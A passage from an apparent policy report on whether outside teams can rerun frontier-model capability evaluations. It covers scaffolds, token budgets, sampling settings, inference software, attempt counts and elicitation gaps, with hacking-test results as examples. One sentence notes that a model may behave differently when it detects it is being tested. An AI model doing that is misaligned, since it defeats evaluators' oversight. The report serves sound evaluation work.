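The exact ranges are uncertain because they come from 36 requests and five models, but they are far larger than the effects of paraphrasing on tests of ability. A regulator might reasonably accept a careful paraphrase of the prompt in a multiple-choice virology test, but it should insist on the exact text, including the standing instructions, for a test of refusals.

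## Rebuilding the agent scaffold and its token budget

A regulator could rerun a multiple-choice test with the right items, prompt and grader. The invented cyber evaluation also needs a scaffold, which the record describes only as "an agent with shell access".

### How a scaffold runs a task

Many scaffolds repeat a simple cycle known as ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses its next action. On one of the invented cyber tasks, an attempt might go like this:

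1. The scaffold sends the model a system prompt, a list of tools and the task, which is to find a secret string on a server.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command that scans the server for open ports.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and returns the output. If the command fails or hangs, the scaffold may return an error, retry or end the attempt.
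4. The conversation grows until it nears the context window, the most text the model can read at once. The scaffold then deletes old turns or replaces them with a summary.
5. The model submits an answer. The scaffold may treat this as final or allow another try, with or without telling the model that it was wrong.
6. The attempt ends when the scaffold accepts an answer or the model reaches a limit on tokens, turns, time or money.

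Building an agent scaffold involves choices at every step, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes its choices unusually fully. Its scaffold stops a tool call after 180 seconds and returns an error. When the conversation passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold has the model summarise the earlier turns. It also ends an attempt if another AI model judges that at least three answers in a row mean the same thing. Another team could just as reasonably stop tool calls after 60 seconds, but a password-cracking program that needed two minutes would then never finish.

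### What "agent with shell access" leaves open

The phrase leaves even the basic design open, as the two scaffolds in *SA-Bench* showed. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes both a plain ReAct scaffold and Triframe, which consults an adviser subagent before every action. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe a general-purpose scaffold from Princeton University in which the model acts only by writing Python code. To search the internet, it has to write and run a program. All three would also fit the phrase, provided the model could run shell commands.

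The scaffold's design sometimes changes a score greatly. Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with three scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which measures whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports 33% with the general-purpose scaffold and 42% with one built for the test. *Claude Code* reports 78% with Anthropic's coding tool as the scaffold. That run cost about half as much as the 42% run, so higher spending does not explain the gain. *CORE-Bench Hard* adds that the coding tool's advantage grew after HAL's maintainers corrected some grading errors by hand.

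Chance does not explain a 36-point gap either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzed 60,000 agent runs on a software-repair test and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

But when METR tested Claude Code with the same model on its own tasks, Claude Code did no better than METR's default scaffolds. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 did not beat them either. A regulator therefore cannot correct for an unknown scaffold by adding a standard number of points. In its *Terminal-Bench* listing, Epoch AI sensibly reports each score for a combination of model and agent tool.

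The sandbox also affects what a shell can do. In The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a corporate network, agents had Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. On an ordinary Linux machine, an agent would have to use part of its token budget to install or write such tools. Downloading them would require internet access, which might also let the agent find a published solution to the task.

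Time limits and hardware also affect scores. Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, recalibrated the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0. It now allows eight hours per task, up from a median of 15 minutes in version 2.0, and the best models rarely run out of time. A second team that assumed the old limit would cut off many attempts that could finish under the new one.

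Regulators could borrow Terminal-Bench's rule for version numbers. Everyone must rerun the test if the maintainers change the agent's tools, prompts or computing resources, but regrading is enough if they change only the grader. By this standard, a regulator that guesses what the sandbox contains is running a different version of the test.

### How the token budget changes the score

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran the most thorough study so far of how token budgets affect evaluation scores. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, using one ReAct scaffold with large budgets. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In five of each model's attempts at a task, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct (or, on the health benchmark, how many points it earned). In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer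 had been saved.

The researchers plotted each model's score against the tokens it had used:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score that attempt i reached, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if attempt i reached its best score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. For tasks scored as right or wrong, S(t) is the share of attempts that produced a correct answer within t tokens.

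The table compares scores at the largest token budget commonly used in published evaluations with scores at the study's own limit. The commonly used budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates, because the original testers limited time or turns instead of tokens.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
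| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and 12 mathematics tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Software engineering performance seems insensitive to the budget only because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

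McFadyen and colleagues also used existing AISI data on two cybersecurity tests. In the first, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, by at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. In the second, The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five had levelled off at a low score and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one, though on average it did not complete every step.

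Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. A token budget that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too small to show everything this year's model can do.

### Two teams, one snapshot

Suppose two teams test the same snapshot on Humanity's Last Exam, one with a limit of 64,000 tokens and the other with a limit of five million. Based on the study's averages, the second team would score about 12 points higher, although neither made a mistake. The gap would be about 15 points if both scaffolds included feedback to the model on wrong answers, and about 8 if neither did.

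In cybersecurity, the token budget can change how dangerous a model looks. AISI has used budgets of both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt. It estimated that the longest challenges one recent model could solve 80% of the time with the smaller budget would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With the larger budget, they would take a skilled person about four hours.

The same budgets could put a model on either side of the invented evaluation's threshold. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If each doubling added three points, a model that scored 62% with the developer's 50 million tokens would score about 49% with the regulator's 2.5 million, just below the 50% threshold for concern. Three points is a modest assumption, since AISI suggests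 that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of more than five points per doubling.

A small budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may be the most worrying. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A regulator with a 10-million-token limit might conclude that a model could not carry out the whole attack when the model had only run out of tokens.

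A missing token budget is easier to work around than a missing scaffold. The regulator can choose a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used each time it solved a task. This record gives an approximate score for every smaller budget, which the regulator can compare with the developer's score. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 100 similar tasks would cost around $5,000. This method assumes that the scaffold does not show the model how many tokens are left, since the model may behave differently when few remain.

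Both teams also have to count tokens the same way. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation on each of 30 turns, and the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model every time, the agent and its tools produce only 60,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 930,000. A budget recorded as "one million tokens", with no definition of which tokens count, could therefore mean two very different budgets.

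Many published records do not state the limits set on the agent. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks and found that 69% omitted a token budget, 77% an overall time limit and 93% a limit on turns. Some testers may have set no such limit, but a reader cannot tell whether a limit was absent or just not reported.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that their results are a lower bound on what extra computing can achieve, because they used one simple scaffold. A better scaffold might raise the scores, and even the flat results on HealthBench might be due to a scaffold that did not suit the test. If a regulator uses a similar general-purpose scaffold and gets a lower score than the developer, the scaffold may be the cause. If it gets a clearly higher score with the same grading rules, the developer's test probably missed some of the model's ability.

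The lower bound depends on a generous scoring rule. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A second team that graded only final answers could therefore get a lower score with the same scaffold and token budget.

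### Scaffolds and safety scores

Scaffolds can also change the results of tests of behaviour. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored answers from six models, each of which Gringras ran in four ways:

- directly, with a single request
- in a ReAct scaffold with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad
- in a multi-agent scaffold, where a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first could revise it once
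- in a map-reduce scaffold, where the model split the question into parts, separate "worker" requests answered the parts, and a final request combined the answers

The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refused the right requests. The overall share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct requests, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

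The small effect of ReAct is weak evidence that agent scaffolds don't change behaviour. The models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had the relevant data, so most of those runs were close to a direct request. The test also used short questions, so the results may not carry over to long tasks such as breaking into a network.

Map-reduce lowered the truthfulness score the most, from 83.5% to 64.2%. Scores on the bias test also fell, while scores on the refusal test improved. The average sycophancy score barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave non-sycophantic answers 16.8 points less often under map-reduce, and Llama 4 gave them 18.8 points more often.

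The answer format seems to cause much of the drop in score. Most questions were multiple choice, but the workers almost never saw the answer options. They answered an open question, and the final request had to turn their replies into a choice. Gringras showed the workers the options on 200 bias and truthfulness questions and measured how much of the lost score returned.

| Model | Change in overall safety score under map-reduce (points) | Share of the loss recovered on the 200 questions |
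|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | None |

Llama 4 has a loss to recover because it did worse on these 200 questions, despite its small overall gain.

An open-ended format does not by itself make answers look less safe. In a separate comparison, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias and from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness. Some of this rise may come from grading, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model marked the others. The fall under map-reduce may instead come from the mismatch between open answers and a multiple-choice question. Gringras could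 not separate the effects of format and poorer reasoning, because restoring the options also changed the workers' prompt.

For a rerun, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. A developer might write that it "divided each question among several copies of the model and combined their answers". A second team could follow that description, show every copy the answer options and get a score that makes Opus 4.6 look much safer.

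### The least a record must contain

To rebuild a scaffold without guessing, a second team needs at least the following:

| Part | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact version of the scaffold, its settings, and its rules for errors and retries |
| Container image | A stored copy of the sandbox's files and software, with its digest, hardware limits and network rules |
| Prompts and tool definitions | The exact text the model received, including the description of each tool |
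| Budget | The limit per attempt, what counts towards it, and whether the model knew it |
| Context handling | When the scaffold shortened the conversation, how it did so, and any limit on the length of tool output |
| Stopping rule | All limits on turns, time and submissions, what feedback the model received, and which answer counted |

A digest is a hash of the container image. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for one because a developer can later attach the same version label to a different image. The digest only identifies the image, so the developer must keep the image as well.

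Prose can replace code for some of this table. It can state a token budget or a time limit just as precisely, and it can describe a simple ReAct loop fairly well if the developer used a public framework. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, with its default method of summarising old turns. Another team could probably build a close copy of the scaffold from their description and the software's version number, but it would still lack the sandbox images that they stored in a private registry.

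A written description cannot replace the sandbox itself, and even complete build instructions may not be enough, because a package downloaded today may differ from the one the developer downloaded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give the example of MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Its makers published the command that builds its image, but the image's digest varies from one build to the next.

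Paraphrasing the prompts and tool descriptions is also risky. Princeton researchers wrote in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that agents often cope well with technical failures but can fail when someone trivially rewords their instructions. The developer already has the exact text, so paraphrasing saves it almost no work.

Another weakness of prose is that people write down what they meant to run, which may differ from what they ran. Gringras registered a plan to allow 1,024 output tokens for direct requests and 2,048 for scaffolded ones, but a configuration error limited every run to 1,024. Gringras reported the error, but a team that rebuilt the scaffold from the original plan instead of the code and settings would have used the wrong limit for scaffolded requests.

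A regulator that has only a prose description can still find out how much the missing code matters by building two scaffolds that fit the description, such as a plain ReAct loop and a more elaborate coding agent, and running both on a sample of the tasks. If the scores are close, the missing details may not matter much for that test. If they are 30 points apart, the regulator should get the developer's code before drawing any conclusion from a rerun.

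## Sampling settings and the software that runs the model

Each request that a rebuilt scaffold sends to the model includes settings that affect the reply. The record of the invented cyber evaluation omits these settings, the software that ran the model, and the number of attempts behind the 62%.

### How a model picks the next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it chooses one. The model then repeats the calculation with that token added to the text, so choosing a different token at one step can change everything after it.

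Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the pick. If token i has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%, so at temperature zero the software takes the most likely token every time. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

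Top-p removes unlikely tokens. A top-p of 0.8 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 80%. For example, if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 60% and 25%, only those two are kept. The seed is the number that fixes the random picks, so the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same text.

Using the wrong temperature can shift the average score. If a model assigns a 60% probability to the right answer on every true-or-false question, it scores about 60% at a temperature of 1 and 100% at zero. *GYROval* (2026) describes a milder example from a researcher named Miller, in which the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. On hard questions, lowering the temperature can reduce the score instead. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would always fail at zero.

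Outsiders can no longer set the temperature on some frontier models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* reports, quoting an error message, that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. A developer's own staff may still be able to change these settings, so a regulator should ask whether they did.

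The main setting left on such models is reasoning effort. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports them all. A separate "pro" mode adds work at any level. If a developer tested at "max" and a regulator left the field blank, the regulator's run would default to "medium" on several GPT-6 models.

The limit on output length can also spoil a rerun. OpenAI counts the model's hidden reasoning towards this limit, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes any visible answer. A grader that doesn't check for this would count the empty reply as a failure.

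Even a careful tester can record a setting that the model never received. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's software for building agents. When a user set the temperature to zero, the software dropped the setting, and Claude ran at its default of about 1. OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning-effort field on newer Claude models until June 2026.

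### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random picks, but the same prompt often gives different text from run to run because the probabilities themselves vary slightly.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the rounding errors depend on how the software splits up those sums.

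Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the splitting varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes because this is faster. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference is enough to change which one is more probable.

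To test this, the AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

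The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix. Other engineers have since adopted the idea, starting with LMSYS in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method that limits the slowdown mainly to the requests that need identical output. But *GYROval* notes that commercial services still don't guarantee identical output. If the developer ran its original test without the fix, using it for the rerun will not reproduce the original transcripts.

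Different texts can receive the same score, since both Feynman answers are correct. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores varied when four small models ran with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model with seven billion parameters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, but only 1.04 points on a set of 500. Higher-precision arithmetic almost eliminated the variation.

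Judging by these numbers, rounding seems to be a serious problem mainly for small tests. Some dangerous-capability tests are small, such as Anthropic's set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Long reasoning also gives small errors more chances to affect the answer. The reasoning model's answers to the 30 problems varied in length by about 9,000 tokens between set-ups, which could push some attempts over a token limit.

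### The effect of the inference software

Inference software loads a model's weights, converts text into tokens and runs the calculations. Testers often treat the many programs that do this as interchangeable.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* by running every combination of three models, five programs, six benchmarks and four sampling settings, all on the same graphics card. Four of the benchmarks covered factual knowledge and two covered social bias. The sampling was greedy, random with the same settings in every program, random with only the output length fixed, or left at each program's defaults.

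The table shows how much each program's scores differed from those of the reference program, Hugging Face's Transformers, under greedy decoding. The figures are averages over 14 measures, in points out of 100.

| Program | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face pipeline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LangChain | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| vLLM | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Ollama | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

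The effect of the choice of program depends heavily on the model. A regulator who checked vLLM only with Gemma would conclude that the choice is harmless, but it does affect Qwen's results. Individual verdicts also changed more than the totals, because gains and losses partly cancelled out. On one bias test, up to 48% of the Llama model's verdicts changed.

Default settings made the differences larger. Under greedy decoding, 46 of 132 comparisons with the reference program were statistically significant, compared with 86 under default settings. Masoudian and colleagues estimate that the program alone accounts for about 39% of the variance seen with default settings, and random sampling and differing defaults account for the rest. They caution that the breakdown is inexact because the causes may interact.

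By default, vLLM stops after 16 tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama has no limit. A 16-token response may end before it gives the answer, which probably helps explain why the default settings affected the factual benchmarks most. But differing defaults can't explain all the differences in results, because the Hugging Face pipeline differed significantly from the reference program in 19 of 33 comparisons in default mode, although the paper lists the same defaults for both.

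These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests were short. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared six programs at temperature zero on the same hardware and found larger effects in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a reasoning model that scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. At the other extreme, a 30-billion-parameter model's scores on the same problems differed by at most 0.09 points between programs.

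Most of the large gap came from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra token at the start of the prompt, even when the researchers told it not to change the prompt, and it penalised repeated words. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Once Pape and colleagues had matched such settings, the remaining differences came from rounding and similar details, which could still raise or lower a score on a 198-question science test by about 3.5 points.

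Neither study tested a frontier model on its developer's own servers. A regulator using the developer's API would avoid many of these problems if the original testers had also used it. But a safety team may test an unreleased snapshot on research software, whose defaults could differ from the API's.

### How many attempts, and how they count

The number of attempts can change a score far more than any of these rounding errors. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, its pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) is about 89%, since 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

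Suppose an evaluation had 100 tasks, and the model had a 20% chance of solving each one on a single attempt. With one attempt per task, the score would vary by chance, falling between about 12% and 28% in 95% of runs. If the developer reported pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, and the regulator measured single attempts, their scores would differ by about 69 points.

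As with the 62% score, a regulator cannot convert one measure into the other without knowing how difficulty varied across the tasks, so the developer has to supply the results for each task.

Even then, there is more than one way to calculate pass@k. If a team made n attempts at a task and c succeeded, the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

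Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in 20 attempts, this formula gives a pass@10 of 96%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the simpler formula gives 89%, and estimates made that way tend to be too low.

An evaluator can also combine attempts by taking a majority vote among the answers or counting only the last one. Sarkar tested some prompts in more than one round and had to choose which results to use. An equally defensible choice would have changed the results for four of eight models and moved the overall figure by seven points.

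The right scoring rule depends on the threat. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying, so pass@10 may be a fair measure of the danger. If a novice following laboratory advice can't tell a good answer from a bad one, single attempts are a better guide. Regulators would benefit from asking for both measures.

### Noise and bias

Some missing details make a rerun's score jump around, and others push it consistently in one direction. Only the jumping around, or noise, shrinks as the regulator repeats the test. If the wrong settings shift the score by b points, and chance gives each run a standard deviation of σ points, the typical error of an average over n independent runs is:

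√(b² + σ²/n)

With a shift of five points and a standard deviation of four, the typical error is 6.4 points after one run and 5.1 after 16, and the regulator cannot reduce it below five by paying for more runs.

| Missing detail | Likely effect on a rerun | Do more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Noise | Yes |
| Batch size and server load | Mostly noise | Yes, if the load varies between runs |
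| Temperature and top-p | Bias | No |
| Reasoning effort and mode | Bias, usually downwards if the regulator sets them too low | No |
| Output limit | Bias, downwards if the limit is too small | No |
| Inference software and its defaults | Bias | No |
| Number of attempts and rule for combining them | Bias, sometimes very large | No |

Consistent results can still be biased. Pape and colleagues ran each set-up with 12 different seeds, and most set-ups gave exactly the same score every time on three of the four benchmarks, but scores still differed between programs. A regulator that gets 58% on every run knows that its own set-up is stable, but the developer's set-up may give 62% just as consistently.

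This is why researchers give conflicting advice about temperature. Masoudian and colleagues recommend greedy decoding for comparing programs, because it removes the noise from random sampling. Yuan and colleagues prefer random sampling with several runs when a team has the resources. For a rerun, the regulator should use the developer's settings. It can add a few greedy runs if it suspects the software is causing a difference.

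### What a run manifest should hold

A run manifest is a file saved with each run, listing everything needed to set it up again. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) are unusually open about not having one for *SlopBench*, a test of repetitive AI writing. They published 19,928 outputs from 18 models but kept no manifest of the dates, temperatures, top-p values or seeds. Other researchers can recompute the scores from the saved outputs but cannot generate the same sample again.

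Pape and colleagues recommend different records for models that testers run themselves, models on a company's service and models reached through a router such as OpenRouter. Combining their lists with the other problems described above gives roughly this:

| Part of the manifest | What it should hold |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The snapshot's identifier, the provider and route, and when the run took place |
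| Software and hardware | The inference program and its version, numerical precision, chip type and number, batch size, and any optimisations |
| Prompt handling | The template that turns messages into tokens, and any tokens the software adds |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalties and seed, including values left at their defaults |
| Reasoning | Effort, mode, output limit, and whether the model could see its reasoning from earlier turns |
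| Attempts | The number per task, the rule for combining them, and how the team treated retries, crashes and cut-off replies |
| Results | The raw output and score of every attempt |

The entry about earlier reasoning matters for agents. By default, GPT-5.6 models see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but OpenAI's earlier models do not. OpenAI's service reports which option it actually used. The manifest should include such reports alongside the tester's requests, because these reports would expose errors like the ones at Agno and OpenRouter.

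Few researchers record this much. Pape and colleagues used an AI model to search for papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 such papers that came without code, only 36% named the inference software. Yet a manifest takes very little effort, because the evaluation software can write most of it.

An outside tester using a commercial service cannot see the batch size, the hardware or many software updates, and has to leave those entries blank. The developer runs the servers and could fill them in, but only if it saves the information when the test is run.

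## Whether a less skilled outside team would understate capability

A run manifest gives a second team the developer's final settings. Without one, the team has to search for good settings itself, which may have taken the developer weeks. A regulator's team with less skill or time could then get a lower score for the same model.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

The argument for expecting a lower score has four steps:

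1. A model's measured ability depends on elicitation.
2. Good elicitation takes skill, time, computing power and knowledge of the particular model.
3. Outside teams usually have less of these than the developer.
4. Outside teams will therefore tend to get lower scores.

The effects of scaffolds and token budgets support the first step. The third step is the weakest, because some outside teams know more about hacking or virology than the developer's staff, and a developer has little commercial reason to search hard for an ability that could delay a release.

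The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a team obtains, S, and the score that better elicitation would obtain from the same model, S*:

g = S* − S

Nobody knows S* for certain, because someone may always find a better method. When two teams run the same tasks on the same snapshot, S* is the same for both. Apart from chance, the difference between their scores is therefore the difference between their gaps:

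S(developer) − S(regulator) = g(regulator) − g(developer)

Suppose the model scores 45% on the invented cyber evaluation when the regulator runs it, while the developer reported 62%. If both teams ran and graded the tasks correctly, the regulator's score understates the model's ability by 17 points more than the developer's does. Both scores may also be too low by another 20 points, which no one could tell by comparing them.

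A model is unlikely to break into dozens of systems by accident, so a score above the threshold usually shows that it has the ability. A lower score may only mean that the team did not find a good method. The regulator's 45% is below the 50% threshold for concern, but it is a poor reason to call the model safe or the developer's report wrong. If the regulator's score had been above the threshold and the developer's below it, the regulator would have strong evidence that the developer had understated the danger.

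High scores can mislead too, if the answers were in the model's training data or the model used a shortcut the testers did not intend. The asymmetry is also weaker for tests of behaviour, since a contrived prompt can produce a high rate of deception that would not occur in ordinary use. A model may behave differently in a rerun if it detects signs of a test, which could raise or lower the score.

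### Early evidence from hacking tests

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in how programs handle memory. Meta concluded that no model did very well on these tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta's method made the tests unrealistically hard. The prompt gave the model a whole program and asked for a single string that would exploit it, without letting it write out any reasoning.

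Their system, Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a debugger and a tool for running Python. The model could take up to 16 steps, and the software automatically checked whether an attack had worked. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt with extra attempts, which separates the effect of the scaffold from that of trying more often. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tests, where 1.00 means complete success on every task.

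| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Extra attempts alone would have raised that to about 0.20, so the scaffold accounts for most of the improvement. The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably could not use the tools reliably. Glazunov and Brand also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

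Some of the gains on a second set of tests came from a flaw in the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption", where Meta had reported 0.16, but many of the programs contained an easy crash that Meta had not intended. The score fell to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, found a similar gap on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 challenges it tried, or about 29%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that Palisade's agents solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

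Those two figures are not directly comparable, because Palisade used newer OpenAI models, a slightly different set of challenges and up to five attempts at each. The results for GPT-4o alone are a fairer comparison. With a basic agent, it solved 26 of the 85 challenges in one attempt each and 43 in ten attempts. With Palisade's best agent, it solved 79 in five attempts.

Several features contributed to the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent solved 81 challenges. When they removed one feature at a time, it solved 77 with a limit of 10 turns instead of 30, 78 without the extra hacking tools, and 73 with the benchmark's original way of reading the model's commands. A second team working from a short description could easily miss several of these features.

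The model may also have seen some of the challenges in training, since the agent occasionally submitted the secret string from an unrelated challenge. A further experiment did not show how much any such exposure had inflated the score, but Turtayev and colleagues believe that most of the improvement was genuine.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains on a common scale. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

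Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual estimates. A gain on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Part of the list is now out of date, since current reasoning models work through problems step by step without a special prompt. A team that adds such a prompt today should expect a smaller benefit.

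### Whether the gap is shrinking

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the strongest models in a simple ReAct scaffold with the best agents that other teams had built on SWE-bench, a software-repair test. The difference was largest in late 2024, when a good scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest model in a simple scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. A weak outside team could therefore make a new model look less capable than the one it replaced.

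The difference later narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the test had become too easy, or builders had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the latest models.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5.

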